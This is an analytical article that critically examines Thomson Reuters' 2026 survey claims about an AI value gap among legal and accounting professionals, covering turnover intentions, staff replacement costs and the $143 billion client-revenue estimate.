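To find out how many more people would consider leaving because of the AI value gap, one would subtract the share who would consider it even without the gap from the 24% who would consider it with the gap. If that share is also 24%, the gap adds nobody. If it is 20%, the gap adds four percentage points, or about 66 of the 1,653 people who reported one. If it is 12%, the gap adds about 198 people and deserves much of the attention it has received.

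The 163 respondents without a gap could help narrow this range. But with so few people, a result of 20% would have a margin of error of about 6 points even in a random sample. They may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers, so Thomson Reuters would need to compare people with similar pay, seniority and employers.

### What happens when the question names a cause

People are usually more likely to agree that AI is a reason for leaving when a survey question names it than to mention it when asked for their own reasons, because someone who already wants to leave can agree with almost any complaint. For example, a tax manager who is mainly unhappy about pay may also dislike the firm's AI tool, the commute and the office attendance rule. Separate surveys on those three complaints could all count the manager as about to leave.

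A survey question that names AI as a reason for leaving also brings it to mind, so people who had not thought about AI when they last considered leaving may decide that it was part of the problem. If the question is hypothetical, they can agree as a protest without having to act on their answer.

In UKG's 2025 study, a third of the workers said they would quit if their employer forced them to use AI in ways that don't make sense. That is surprisingly few, given that the question described an employer behaving unreasonably. When UKG ranked the reasons why the same workers would quit, financial strain came first.

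Similarly, nearly four in ten of ACCA's respondents would consider leaving if they had to spend more time in the office, including 43% of middle managers and 32% of senior leaders. Thomson Reuters also found the greatest risk of departure among mid-level professionals, so people at that level may be more willing to leave over many kinds of grievance.

The surveys become easier to compare when each percentage appears with the cause that respondents were asked to consider.

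| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Named cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Professionals with an AI value gap | Considering leaving within two years | Unclear | 24% |
| Tilo, on ZipRecruiter | Workers in general | Planning to leave | Employer's view or use of AI | 25.1% |
| Blake, on UKG | Gen Z frontline workers at companies using AI | Planning to leave | AI made work worse | 58% |
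| Davison, on UKG | Frontline workers | Would quit | Being forced to use AI senselessly | About 33% |
| ACCA | Finance professionals | Would consider leaving | More days in the office | Nearly 40% |
| ACCA | Finance professionals | Expect next role to be elsewhere | None | 52% |
| Recruiting Headlines, on Robert Half | US professionals | Plan to look for a job within six months | None | 46% |

Another Robert Half result makes the figure for young frontline workers look less remarkable. According to Recruiting Headlines, 55% of Gen Z professionals in the United States planned to look for a new job in the second half of 2026, whatever the reason. The two groups do different work, mostly in different countries, but young people clearly consider leaving their jobs even without a grievance about AI.

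Thomson Reuters has not published the question behind the 24% figure, so it is unclear what the figure measures. If the question did not mention AI, the figure includes people considering leaving for any reason, because nearly everyone in the survey reported a value gap. If the question did mention AI, the figure includes people who would be considering leaving anyway but agreed that AI was a factor. Either way, it doesn't show how many would stay if their employer used AI better.

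In its next survey, Thomson Reuters could measure the effect of the wording by asking a random half of respondents about leaving without giving a reason, and asking the other half a version that names AI as the reason. Everyone considering leaving could then give their main reason in their own words, before any other question mentions AI. With 908 people in each half, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to come from chance.

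## How often people who think of leaving resign

Even a perfectly worded question could measure only what professionals were thinking in the spring of 2026. Estimating how many will resign also requires knowing how often people who consider leaving a job actually leave. Psychologists and economists have studied this for decades, usually by surveying employees and checking later who has left.

A 2000 meta-analysis by Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, which pooled the results of many earlier studies, found that the intention to leave a job is one of the best predictors of leaving it, according to *Who stays unwillingly in a job?* (Böckerman, Ilmakunnas and colleagues, 2013). *Job Satisfaction, Organizational Commitment, Turnover Intention, and Turnover* (Tett and Meyer, 1993), an older meta-analysis, pooled 178 samples from 155 studies and found that dissatisfaction leads to turnover almost entirely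 through intentions to leave. If poor AI leads professionals to quit, their intentions to leave should rise first, so Thomson Reuters had good reason to ask about them.

### What the correlation predicts

Researchers usually measure the link between intending to leave and leaving with a correlation, which is 0 if intentions are no help in predicting who will leave and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Published estimates from pooled studies include 0.45 and 0.50. These are strong correlations for research on human behaviour, but they do not mean that 45% or 50% of people who think of leaving will resign. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in turnover that goes with differences in intention, here between a fifth and a quarter. The rest goes with other factors, such as job offers, a partner's career or a new manager.

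The share of people considering leaving who then resign also depends on how many people leave in total. Suppose that 24 of a firm's 100 staff are considering leaving and that the correlation is 0.45. The table shows the results if 10, 20 or 30 of the 100 eventually leave.

| Staff who leave, out of 100 | Share of the 24 considering it who leave | Share of the other 76 who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 2% |
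| 20 | 52% | 10% |
| 30 | 67% | 18% |

In every row, people who were considering leaving are far more likely to resign than their colleagues. But with the same correlation, the share of them who resign can be a third or two-thirds depending on the firm's overall turnover, so estimating resignations from the 24% requires knowing that turnover.

The correlation between answers to the Thomson Reuters question and actual resignations is probably lower than 0.45. Psychologists often measure turnover intention with several questions and a scale of answers, which separates a passing thought from a firm plan. "Considering leaving within two years" covers both. The time between the survey and the count of leavers also affects the correlation, and two years is long enough for many people to change their minds.

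### What happened to Finnish employees

*Job Disamenities, Job Satisfaction, Quit Intentions, and Actual Separations* (Böckerman and Ilmakunnas, 2009) shows what Finnish employees did after saying they would like to leave their jobs. The study linked interviews that Finland's statistics office held with 2,978 employees in late 1997 to official job records for 1998 to 2002, so its results did not depend on anyone's memory or on who replied to a second survey.

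Half of the employees interviewed said they would change jobs if they could get the same pay elsewhere, but only about 15% had looked for another job in the previous six months, and 6% in the previous four weeks. Over the next five years, 38% of all the employees moved to a different workplace at least once.

The published figures give the share of each group that moved, which is enough to calculate the share of people outside the group who moved.

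| Answer in 1997 | Share of employees | Changed workplace by 2002 | Changed workplace among all others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would change jobs for the same pay | 49.5% | 42.0% | about 35% | 7 points |
| Looked for a job in the past six months | 15.2% | 46.6% | about 37% | 10 points |
| Looked for a job in the past four weeks | 6.4% | 50.3% | about 38% | 13 points |

Most people who said they would switch were still in the same workplace five years later, and so were about half of those who had recently been looking. More than a third of those who had not wanted to switch moved anyway. If each answer is treated as a yes or no, these differences correspond to correlations of about 0.07, far below the pooled estimates.

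The link may be so weak here for several reasons. Five years is a long time, and the question about equal pay was easy to say yes to, since half the workforce did. The records also do not show why anyone left. They mix resignations with layoffs, which affect people whether or not they want to go, and they include moves between two sites of the same company. Both would make the groups look more alike than records of resignations alone would. Finland was also still recovering from a deep recession, with unemployment at 12.7% in 1997.

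The study is still a reason to be cautious about the Thomson Reuters figure. If a large share of staff can easily answer yes to a question about leaving, the yes answers will include many people who never leave and miss many who do.

### From considering to searching

Searching for a new job takes more time and courage than thinking about leaving, especially in a small profession where the next employer may know the current one. Someone who has updated a CV and called a recruiter has therefore shown more determination than someone who has only considered a move.

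People who are already searching for a job have also completed one of the steps between thinking of leaving and resigning. Suppose, using invented rates, that half the people who consider leaving start to search, half of those who search get an offer, and 60% of those with an offer accept it. Then 15% of the people considering leaving would resign, compared with 30% of those already searching. Whatever the real rates are, some people will drop out at every step. Searching can also persuade people to stay. An accountant, for example, might find that other firms pay no better and have the same poor software.

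Böckerman and Ilmakunnas found some support for this difference. In simple models, all three answers in the table predicted who would move. They then allowed for hidden traits, such as restlessness, that might make a person more likely both to want a new job and to get one. In that analysis, only a search in the past four weeks still had a statistically clear link to moving.

Thomson Reuters did not publish how many respondents were looking for another job. The closest figure it gives is that 13% of people with a value gap were considering leaving within 12 months. A shorter time frame probably predicts resignations better than a longer one, but a person can consider leaving within the year without applying for a job.

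Counting only people who search for jobs would miss some departures. Böckerman and colleagues cite evidence that roughly 30% of people who leave a job do so because of an unsolicited offer. In their own analysis, employees in the top three-quarters of the pay range were 12 or 13 percentage points more likely to change workplace than those in the lowest quarter, although they did not search more. The researchers suggest this is because employers approach well-paid people directly. Many lawyers and accountants are well paid, so a firm may lose a senior associate who was not considering leaving until a recruiter called.

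### Grievances that do not lead to departures

Some complaints make people want to leave their jobs but do not make them more likely to leave. Böckerman and colleagues studied how problems at work affected whether employees wanted to switch jobs, searched for new ones and moved. They adjusted for age, education, pay and other factors. Employees who had experienced discrimination were 11 percentage points more likely to want to switch and 7 points more likely to have searched, but discrimination had no clear effect on whether they moved.

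Poor promotion prospects made employees about 9 points more likely to want to switch and 4 points more likely to search, but 6 points less likely to change workplace. These employees may have moved less because some of them lacked the skills or record needed for promotion, and other employers noticed this too.

A lack of good AI tools could have a similar double effect. A tax adviser whose firm has none has a reason to leave, but also has little experience to show a rival firm that uses them every day. The mid-career professionals Thomson Reuters worries about are less likely to lack that experience because they use AI heavily. There are no figures yet for either possibility.

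An intention to leave can also disappear before anyone acts on it. Böckerman and colleagues point out that it may depend on mood, or that a talk with a supervisor may resolve the cause. In their data, insecurity at work, such as the threat of dismissal or unforeseen changes, made employees 8 points more likely to want to switch jobs. Among those who felt they lacked their supervisor's support, the effect was 21 points. They suggest that employees with a supportive supervisor are more likely to ask for improvements than to plan to leave.

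The same could happen with AI over two years. Tools have improved quickly since the survey, and a firm that buys a good one in 2027 may keep some of the people who were considering leaving in 2026.

Other people still want to leave but feel they cannot. Psychologists call them reluctant stayers, as opposed to enthusiastic leavers, who want to leave and can. *The effects of proximal withdrawal states on job attitudes, job searching* (2016) reports two studies in which reluctant stayers felt about as little emotional commitment to their employer as enthusiastic leavers did, so a low resignation rate can hide a good deal of discontent. Böckerman and colleagues cite research linking staying unwillingly to lateness and absence.

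### The job market in late 2026

How many people feel stuck depends largely on the job market. In the Finnish data, regional unemployment strongly affected whether people changed workplace but had almost no effect on whether they wanted to. Each extra percentage point of unemployment made an employee about 1.4 percentage points less likely to change workplace over the five years. By that estimate, an employee in a region with 15% unemployment was about 14 percentage points less likely to change workplace than a similar employee in a region with 5%.

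The American job market of 2026 is unusual because unemployment is low even though employers are hiring few people. Marketplace's *Quits ticked up, but economists say it’s still a terrible time* (2026) reported in November that the hiring rate was about the same as in 2012 and 2013, when the country was still recovering from the financial crisis. Lawyers who want to leave will have more trouble finding another job, though those who stay have some protection because employers are keeping the staff they have.

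In October, 2.1% of American employees resigned, slightly fewer than in September, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Employers hired at a monthly rate of 3.4% and laid off or dismissed 1%, which is close to a historic low. ZipRecruiter's *October Job Openings Rise, Hinting at a Labor Market Rebound* put the resignation rate a year earlier, in October 2025, at 1.8%, the lowest since May 2020, and described workers as "feeling stuck in place".

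The slowdown is sharper in office work than these averages show. The table compares July 2025 with July 2026, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Hires and departures are percentages of that month's employment, and departures include layoffs and retirements as well as resignations.

| Sector | Hires, July 2025 | Hires, July 2026 | All departures, July 2025 | All departures, July 2026 |
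|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US employers | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Professional and business services | 4.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Across the economy, little changed over the year. But hiring fell by 14% in professional and business services, which includes law and accounting firms, and by 39% in finance and insurance, where many in-house professionals work. The number of people leaving their jobs also fell in both sectors. This would fit with people waiting to find another job before they leave, though fewer layoffs could also explain part of the fall in departures.

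In October, Irwin reports, job openings rose by 108,000 in professional and business services and by 162,000 in finance and insurance, two sectors where AI seems most likely to replace people. The overall hiring rate did not change. If hiring picks up, some of the people who considered leaving in the spring of 2026 may leave in 2027, even if they are no unhappier about AI.

Across all employers in July, 3.1 million of the 5.1 million departures, or 61%, were resignations. If that share also holds in finance and insurance, about 1% of staff there resigned that month. At that pace, there would be about 12 resignations for every 100 jobs in one year and about 23 in two. So even if everyone in the 24% resigned within two years, their resignation rate would be close to that of finance and insurance at July's pace, and turnover was low that month.

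The same calculation for professional and business services gives about 29 resignations per 100 jobs in a year. That figure is a poor guide to law and accounting firms because the sector also includes temporary agency workers, cleaners and security guards, who tend to change jobs more often. The bureau also leaves out partners in unincorporated businesses, and many law firms are unincorporated. Both estimates count resignations rather than people, so a job that two people leave in a year counts twice.

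### What workers did when they got AI

Surveys record what people believe AI will make them do. A better test is to give some workers AI and see whether they stay longer than the others. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known study of this kind and followed more than 5,000 customer support agents. A software company gave the agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. They got it at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

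Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. In an early version of the paper, from 2023, the researchers also reported that agents with the assistant were less likely to leave, mainly those in the job for less than six months. The evidence on leaving is weaker than the evidence on speed. The researchers could measure the same agent's speed before and after the assistant arrived, but an agent leaves a job only once, so they had to compare different agents.

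The finding fits Thomson Reuters' argument that useful AI helps an employer keep staff. But support agents have a very different job from lawyers. Many agents leave within months because the work is stressful and customers are rude, and a tool that quickly supplies a good answer relieves much of that stress. A junior lawyer who finds the work hard may expect to stay for several years anyway, because the training and the firm's name lead to better jobs. The same tool could make a lawyer more likely to leave if it shortens how long the lawyer needs to become useful to a competitor.

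The study also compared having AI with not having it. Most of the professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey already use AI and complain that they get less from it than they could. To test whether closing that gap keeps people from leaving, a firm would need to compare staff who have good tools with staff who have poor ones. A law firm that introduces a new tool one office at a time could do this without asking anyone about their plans, by using its own records of when each office got the tool and when each person resigned.

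### A firm of 200 professionals

In a firm of 200 professionals who answered exactly as the Thomson Reuters respondents did, 182 would see an AI value gap. Of those, 24%, or about 44 people, would be considering leaving within two years, about 24 of them within 12 months. How many of the 44 would resign depends on the uncertainties above.

Estimating how many people the firm will lose because of the gap also requires the share of the 44 who resign and the share of those resignations that would have happened anyway.

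The low estimate uses the Finnish study, in which 42% of the people who said they would switch moved within five years. At a steady pace, that is about 20% within two years, or 9 of the 44. Among people who did not want to switch, 35% moved within five years, which is five-sixths of 42%. If five-sixths of the 9 would have left anyway, the firm would lose one or two people in two years because of the gap.

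In the high estimate, half of the 44 resign, which is about what a correlation of 0.45 implies if a fifth of all staff leave within two years. Suppose too that without the gap, 12% of the people who have one would be considering leaving, instead of 24%. Then half of the 22 people who resign would have left anyway, and the firm loses the other 11 because of the gap.

The table combines each assumption about resignations with each assumption about people who would have left anyway.

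| Share of the 44 who resign | Five-sixths would have left anyway | Half would have left anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (9 people) | 1 or 2 lost because of the gap | 4 lost because of the gap |
| 50% (22 people) | 4 lost because of the gap | 11 lost because of the gap |

The 24% loss of talent in the press release's warning would be 48 people at this firm. The high estimate is 11, less than a quarter as many, which works out to five or six people a year, or just under 3% of the staff. It may still be too high, because some of the 11 might have accepted a recruiter's offer even if they had been happy with the firm's AI.

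The estimated loss depends most on how many of those who resign would have left anyway. Lowering that share from five-sixths to half triples the loss, while going from the low to the high assumption about resignations multiplies it by 2.5. There is also much less evidence about this share. A firm can count resignations in its own records and check them against a staff survey, but no record shows who would have stayed if the AI had been better.

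Exit interviews can help a little if the firm also asks people where they are going. An auditor who leaves for a firm with the same software and a higher salary probably did not go because of the software. If an auditor takes a pay cut to join a firm with much better tools, that is stronger evidence for Thomson Reuters' account than many people saying they are considering leaving.

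## What lost staff and lost clients would cost

Thomson Reuters estimates that replacing one professional costs $232,000, and that about $143 billion of revenue in the United States comes from clients who are reconsidering their law and accounting firms. The company explains the revenue figure in two sentences and does not explain the replacement cost.

Thomson Reuters gives the $232,000 figure twice in its web report, both times as an estimate with no source or method. The company calls it an average on its European website, and Runyon applies it to each employee, but neither page states who calculated it. Readers cannot tell whether the figure includes lost billings, which country's salaries it reflects, or whether it describes a junior auditor or a senior lawyer.

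### How to estimate the cost of replacing someone

One way to estimate the cost of replacing an employee is to add up each expense. *Retaining Top Talent Still a Requirement for Firms* (Journal of Accountancy, 2010) gives a worked example for an accountant on $60,000 a year. Recruiting costs $10,000, and interviewing five candidates takes 25 hours of a recruiter's time, worth $3,750. A temporary worker fills the post for four weeks at a cost of $6,000. The new accountant then needs 25 hours of training, which costs another $3,750, and produces $9,000 less work while settling in. The total is $32,500, or 54% of the salary.

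The $6,000 listed for the temporary worker is debatable, because the firm saves about $4,600 in salary while the post is empty, so the extra cost is only about $1,400. But the list leaves out any billings or clients that the firm loses, and its prices are 16 years old.

The other method is to multiply the person's salary by a standard number, which is quicker but doesn't show which costs are included. *The 12 Reasons Your Staff Hates Your Firm* (Rosenberg, 2016) puts almost all estimates for accounting firms between 1 and 1.5 times annual pay. Accounting Today reported roughly half the salary, while a later article in the Journal of Accountancy put the "hard cost" alone at 1.5 to 2 times. Replacing an accountant on $100,000 could therefore cost from $50,000 to $200,000.

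Law Journal Newsletters (2006) put the cost of replacing a law associate at one to two times annual salary, and added that lost knowledge and low morale might cost even more. A replacement cost of $232,000 would imply a salary of $116,000 if replacing someone costs twice their salary, or $464,000 if it costs half. The $232,000 figure is believable for an American lawyer but probably high for a junior accountant.

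Many articles about law firms quote a range of $200,000 to $500,000 for the cost of losing an associate. One of them, *The Attrition Antidote* (Masson and Styler, 2022), on Thomson Reuters' own website, includes the original cost of recruiting and training the associate as well as the cost of the replacement. This risks double counting, because the firm has already spent the money on the first associate, and what it loses when that person leaves is roughly what it then pays to train another.

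The range is also old. Above the Law's *How Does Associate Attrition Impact the Bottom Line?* attributes it to a 2017 update from NALP, an American association for legal careers, and Law360's *5 Firm Structure Changes To Adequately Address Atty Burnout* still used it alongside attrition figures for 2024. In between, according to Masson and Styler, many of the 100 largest US firms raised associates' salaries above $200,000 for the first time. If the range was right in 2017, it should be higher now.

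*The Million Dollar Problem Law Firms Can No Longer Ignore*, from the software company BigHand, cites a much higher cost for losing a third-year associate: $651,000 to $951,000 in 2023, and more than $1 million a year later. BigHand says the cost can reach $2 million to $3 million if one departure prompts others. BigHand sells tools for allocating work and retaining lawyers, so, like Thomson Reuters, it benefits when departures look expensive.

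BriefGlance's *US Firms Project 50% Turnover Surge in 2026, Cost Climbs to $45,236* puts the average for US companies of all kinds at $45,236, about a fifth of Thomson Reuters' figure. Professionals earn more than most employees, and many also bill by the hour, so an estimate of the cost depends most on whether it includes lost billings.

JD Supra counts the difference between what a lawyer costs the firm and what the lawyer brings in as a direct cost. It says the average associate breaks even between the second and third years, so a firm that loses an associate after one year has not recovered its investment. Losing an associate after five years means losing a source of profit.

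An example with invented numbers shows the effect of including billings. A lawyer earning $150,000 a year bills 1,600 hours at $300 an hour, which brings in $480,000. The lawyer resigns, the post stays empty for three months, and the new hire bills half the usual hours for the first six months. The firm pays a recruiter 25% of the salary. Colleagues spend 40 hours on interviews and 40 on training, all of which they could have billed at $300 an hour.

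| Item | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's fee | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Interviews | $12,000 | $49,500 |
| Training | $12,000 | $61,500 |
| New hire's lower billings for six months | $120,000 | $181,500 |
| No billings for three months | $120,000 | $301,500 |

If the firm counts only hiring and training, the resignation costs $61,500. With lost billings, the same resignation costs nearly five times as much.

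The $301,500 is too high, though, because the firm saves $37,500 in salary while the post is empty. If colleagues with spare time take over half the missing work, the firm also keeps $60,000 of the billings, and the cost falls to $204,000, a little below Thomson Reuters' $232,000. Their figure is therefore reasonable for a well-paid lawyer at a firm that bills by the hour, but small changes in the assumptions shift it by tens of thousands of dollars.

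The estimate in the table fits in-house departments less well, and at least 22% of the survey's respondents work in one. Lost billings make up four-fifths of the total, but a corporate legal department doesn't bill anyone. The company may still have to pay an outside firm to do the work until a new lawyer arrives.

Some employers will not replace an employee who quits. In its paper for law firms, Thomson Reuters reports that professionals expect AI to reduce the number of junior posts, while mid-level and senior posts hold steady or grow slightly. A firm that already planned to employ fewer juniors would save a salary when one resigned.

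### The bill for a firm of 200

In the 200-professional firm from the discussion of resignations, about 44 people were considering leaving within two years. Replacing all of them at $232,000 each would cost about $10.2 million. But only an estimated 9 to 22 would actually resign, including about two to 11 because of the AI value gap.

The table shows what these outcomes would cost using three figures for the cost of replacing an employee: the average for all US companies, Thomson Reuters' estimate, and the top of the usual range for law associates.

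| Departures in two years | At $45,236 each | At $232,000 each | At $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44, everyone considering it | $2.0 million | $10.2 million | $22.0 million |
| 22, high estimate of resignations | $1.0 million | $5.1 million | $11.0 million |
| 9, low estimate of resignations | $0.4 million | $2.1 million | $4.5 million |
| 11, high estimate of those due to the gap | $0.5 million | $2.6 million | $5.5 million |
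| 2, low estimate of those due to the gap | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |

Even if Thomson Reuters' replacement cost is exactly right, the gap costs this firm between about $0.5 million and $2.6 million over two years, not $10.2 million. Uncertainty about how many people leave because of AI matters about as much as uncertainty about what each departure costs.

These totals also give a rough limit on what better AI is worth to the firm as a way to keep staff. The gap costs about $6,400 per professional per year in the high estimate and about $1,200 in the low one. If software, training and support together cost $3,000 per person and closed the gap, they would pay for themselves through retention alone in the high estimate but not in the low one. The firm might still want them for better or faster work.

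Ordinary turnover costs much more than departures due to the AI value gap. Law360 cites the NALP Foundation as finding that associate attrition rose to 20% in 2024. At that rate, a firm with 200 associates would lose 40 a year, which would cost $9.3 million at $232,000 each. The high estimate for departures due to the AI value gap is about $1.3 million a year, or one-seventh as much. A managing partner who wants to cut the cost of turnover may find cheaper ways to prevent the other departures, such as fairer workloads.

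Losing staff can also mean losing clients. According to BigHand, 77% of law firms say they have lost a client or a piece of work because nobody handed over the relationship properly. BigHand also quotes a client's complaint about paying to train new lawyers in the client's business. Replacement cost estimates rarely include these losses, since a firm may not know why a client stopped sending work.

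### How 32% became $143 billion

The $143 billion estimate covers clients who may choose to leave. Thomson Reuters says in its press release that 32% of corporate clients will reconsider their relationships with providers within 12 months, and that a third of those say this puts more than $1 million of annual work at risk. The company then "applied" these findings to the US legal and accounting markets. Like the $32 billion estimate in the 2025 edition, the figure comes from multiplying survey answers by the size of a market.

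Thomson Reuters does not give the size of the market, but dividing $143 billion by 32% gives about $447 billion. If the company had also multiplied by a third, to count only clients with more than $1 million at risk, the market would have to be about $1.34 trillion, twice the total revenue of the US legal and accounting industries. So the company appears not to have used the one-third figure, and the $143 billion appears to be all the revenue from clients who are reconsidering, even if they might move only a little of it.

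Official data contain two totals close to $447 billion. Quarterly legal services revenue for 2025 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5411* (2026) adds up to $447.4 billion. This total is almost identical, but it excludes accountants, whom the press release includes.

The other total covers both professions but only their business clients. In the four quarters to mid-2025, these clients paid $274.1 billion for legal services, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411* (2026). They paid another $172.3 billion for accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll services, according to the bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5412* (2025). The total is $446.4 billion.

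Industry revenue totals are too broad to estimate the cost of lost staff and clients. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5412* (2026) shows that accounting and related services earned $219.9 billion from all customers in 2025. The bureau's *Total Revenue for Offices of Certified Public Accountants* (2024) covers a narrower group, which earned $132.2 billion in 2022.

| Revenue counted | Total | 32% of the total |
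|---|---|---|
| Legal services, all customers, 2025 | $447.4 billion | $143.2 billion |
| Legal and accounting services, business clients only, year to mid-2025 | $446.4 billion | $142.8 billion |
| Legal services and certified public accountants, all customers, 2022 | $495.6 billion | $158.6 billion |
| Legal and accounting services, all customers, 2025 | $667.2 billion | $213.5 billion |

Thomson Reuters more likely used the total for business clients, because it surveyed corporate clients and its press release mentions both professions. If it used the total for legal services instead, that figure includes about a third from non-business customers, such as people getting divorced, whom the survey did not cover. The company may also have used a private market estimate of about the same size.

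### How much of it is at risk

Whichever total Thomson Reuters used, the method overstates how much work each client might move. A company might spend $20 million a year on ten law firms and be unhappy with how two of them use AI. If those two do $1.5 million of its work, the company would truthfully say that it was reconsidering relationships and that more than $1 million was at risk. The method would count all $20 million, including the $18.5 million that goes to firms the company is happy with.

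The answers also come from only 404 professionals in corporate departments, so the 32% represents at most about 129 people, and the third with more than $1 million at risk about 43. Even a random sample of 404 would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Each point is worth about $4.5 billion, so chance alone could put the result anywhere from about $123 billion to $163 billion. The 404 work in 36 countries, but Thomson Reuters applied their answers to the United States alone.

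Over half of the group also work for organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, according to Thomson Reuters. Such a company can have its own legal department, several outside firms to compare and staff who negotiate fees. A builder with 30 employees may have one long-standing accountant and no in-house lawyer to answer the survey, but the fees it pays are still part of the market total.

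The skew would matter less if large companies did most of the spending. If they account for half of the $447 billion, and 32% of them are reconsidering but only 15% of smaller companies are, the total would be about $105 billion instead of $143 billion. Thomson Reuters could improve its estimate by asking each client how much it spends and how much of that it might move.

Many of these clients have not started to reconsider. The press release describes the $143 billion as "under active reconsideration", but the web report defines the 32% as clients who have already reconsidered or plan to within 12 months. Among in-house lawyers, the law firm paper reports that only 11%, or about 22 people, are already reconsidering. Another 22% will do so if they don't see value from AI, so a firm that shows them value may never face a review. If 11% held for the whole market, the revenue under active reconsideration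 would be about $49 billion.

The company blurred this distinction in an article a month later. Thomson Reuters' *What the "2026 Future of Professionals Report" says* (2026) reports that almost a third of corporate legal professionals "are reconsidering" relationships with firms that do not show clear value from AI. LawNext went further, writing in its opening paragraph that the shortfall was starting to result in "lost clients", which the survey did not measure.

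A client who reconsiders a firm may still keep it. Changing law firms in the middle of a lawsuit means paying new lawyers to learn what the old ones already know. The client might instead ask for a discount or a demonstration of the firm's AI tools, or move only one type of work. If one in ten reconsidering clients moved a quarter of their work, about $3.6 billion of work would move, or 2.5% of the $143 billion. Those two rates are invented, because Thomson Reuters did not follow up on what clients did.

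Even that money would mostly stay within the industry. When a company moves its tax work from one accounting firm to another, the second firm gains the revenue the first one loses. The two professions as a whole lose revenue only if clients pay lower fees, do the work themselves or stop buying it. So $143 billion may fairly describe the work firms could compete for, but not their combined losses.

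### What clients ask for and what they do

In the survey, 78% of corporate clients (and 89% of corporate tax clients) say it is very important or essential to get AI-enabled quality improvements from the firms they hire. Only 6% say most or all of their providers deliver them.

The contrast is less stark than it looks, because the 6% leaves out clients who see improvements from only some of their firms, such as a company that gets better work from two of its five law firms. Clients may also miss some improvements. If a law firm uses AI to catch a mistake in a contract before sending it out, the client sees only the correct contract it expected.

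In its other 2026 survey, Thomson Reuters found that two-thirds of corporate respondents want their outside firms to use AI, but fewer than 20% require it. Many professionals receive conflicting instructions from different clients. Clients would also struggle to judge the results of their firms' AI use, since few measure the results of their own. In Britain, only 12% of respondents from corporate legal departments say their organisation tracks the return on its AI tools, according to Thomson Reuters' *State of the UK Legal Market 2026* (2026).

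Law firms do not seem worried about losing clients over AI. Only 11% of law firm professionals believe they could begin to lose clients within 12 months, and half believe they would not lose any. Tax and audit firms are more anxious, and 32% of their professionals already see consequences such as lost clients or expect them within a year. Thomson Reuters takes the lawyers' calm as a sign that they have not understood the danger. They may be complacent, but they have also heard clients threaten to leave before and know how often clients actually do.

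None of Thomson Reuters' publications on the survey names a client that has changed firms, negotiated lower fees or taken work in-house because of AI. Business spending on legal services was still growing when the survey took place. According to the Census Bureau, it rose 10.7% in 2025, to $294.9 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 6.6% higher than a year earlier. Among British clients, 44% plan to increase their international legal budgets in the coming year.

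The data do not yet show that businesses as a group are cutting their spending on lawyers. But total spending could rise even while a good deal of work moves between firms, and higher hourly rates can make up for fewer hours of work. The 12 months clients had in mind also run until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to say they did not follow through.

Lower prices may be a bigger threat to firms than departures. Among in-house lawyers, 71% expect firms to change how they charge as they use more AI, and only 15% expect fees to stay the same or rise. But 28% of law firm respondents say their firm has changed its pricing because of AI, while 62% say it has not. If every client in a $447 billion market won a 5% discount, firms would lose about $22 billion a year even if no client left.

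Clients could also do more of the work themselves. Thomson Reuters reports that nearly a third of in-house lawyers already work in departments that use AI mainly to handle more work. Contract review and other routine jobs are the easiest to bring in-house. Those departments are also under pressure, since 15% of corporate professionals say they already see financial consequences from slow progress on AI, and another 29% expect them within a year. A head of legal who has to save money might cut the budget for outside firms before cutting staff.

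### The training of juniors

Thomson Reuters also warns that AI could weaken the training of junior staff, but it does not estimate what this would cost. Junior lawyers and accountants have traditionally learned by doing simple work, such as reading contracts for unusual clauses or checking receipts against accounts, and AI now does much of it. In the survey, 71% of professionals believe that people early in their careers need structured support from experienced colleagues to develop the skills that AI may displace, and 28% are concerned about AI's effect on the quality of mentoring.

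Lawyers expect trusted judgment to take 1.7 years longer to develop, while tax professionals expect it to take a year less. The law firm paper gives the delay as about one year and doesn't explain the difference.

All of these numbers are forecasts. Nobody has yet compared a generation of lawyers trained with today's AI to one trained without it, and the respondents were describing other people's careers. Their own experience may also affect their answers. A partner who spent three years reviewing documents by hand may find it hard to believe that anyone can learn the job another way.

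The disagreement could still have a good reason. A mistake in a tax calculation often shows up quickly because the figures don't match. A junior who works through more returns with AI therefore gets more chances to learn. A badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until the parties fall out five years later. If AI writes the clause and a partner corrects it, the junior may never find out what was wrong with it.

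Trials on learning have so far been small and short. In the trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, using AI early in a task did not weaken their later understanding of the law. That is mildly reassuring, but the trial tested understanding of material the students had just worked on. Trusted judgment takes years to develop, and it includes knowing when a client is leaving something out or when a technically correct answer is bad advice. In the research on accountants, the less experienced ones sometimes trusted AI when they should not have, so juniors may need judgment to use the tool that is supposed to help them develop it.

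A firm can at least estimate what it would lose if juniors took longer to develop trusted judgment. Suppose a lawyer with that judgment earns the firm $100,000 a year more than a junior whose work a partner still has to check. A delay of 1.7 years would then cost $170,000 per junior, not far below Thomson Reuters' estimate of the cost of replacing an experienced professional. If tax professionals are right about their own field, a tax firm with the same difference in earnings would gain $100,000 per junior, because juniors would develop that judgment a year sooner.

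Departures could make a delay worse, because the people who train juniors are often the mid-career professionals whom Thomson Reuters considers most likely to leave. Even if they stay, they may not have time to train juniors. The law firm paper points out that if juniors need more support while mid-level lawyers bill as many hours as before or more, it is unclear who will provide it.

Thomson Reuters advises larger firms to decide which tasks juniors should keep before AI takes them over by default. Having juniors do this work without AI also costs money. If a junior spends four hours a week on work that would take one hour with AI, the firm loses three hours a week, or 138 hours over a 46-week working year. At $200 an hour, that is $27,600 a year, or about $83,000 over three years. In this example, the practice would have to prevent about half of the 1.7-year delay to pay for itself.
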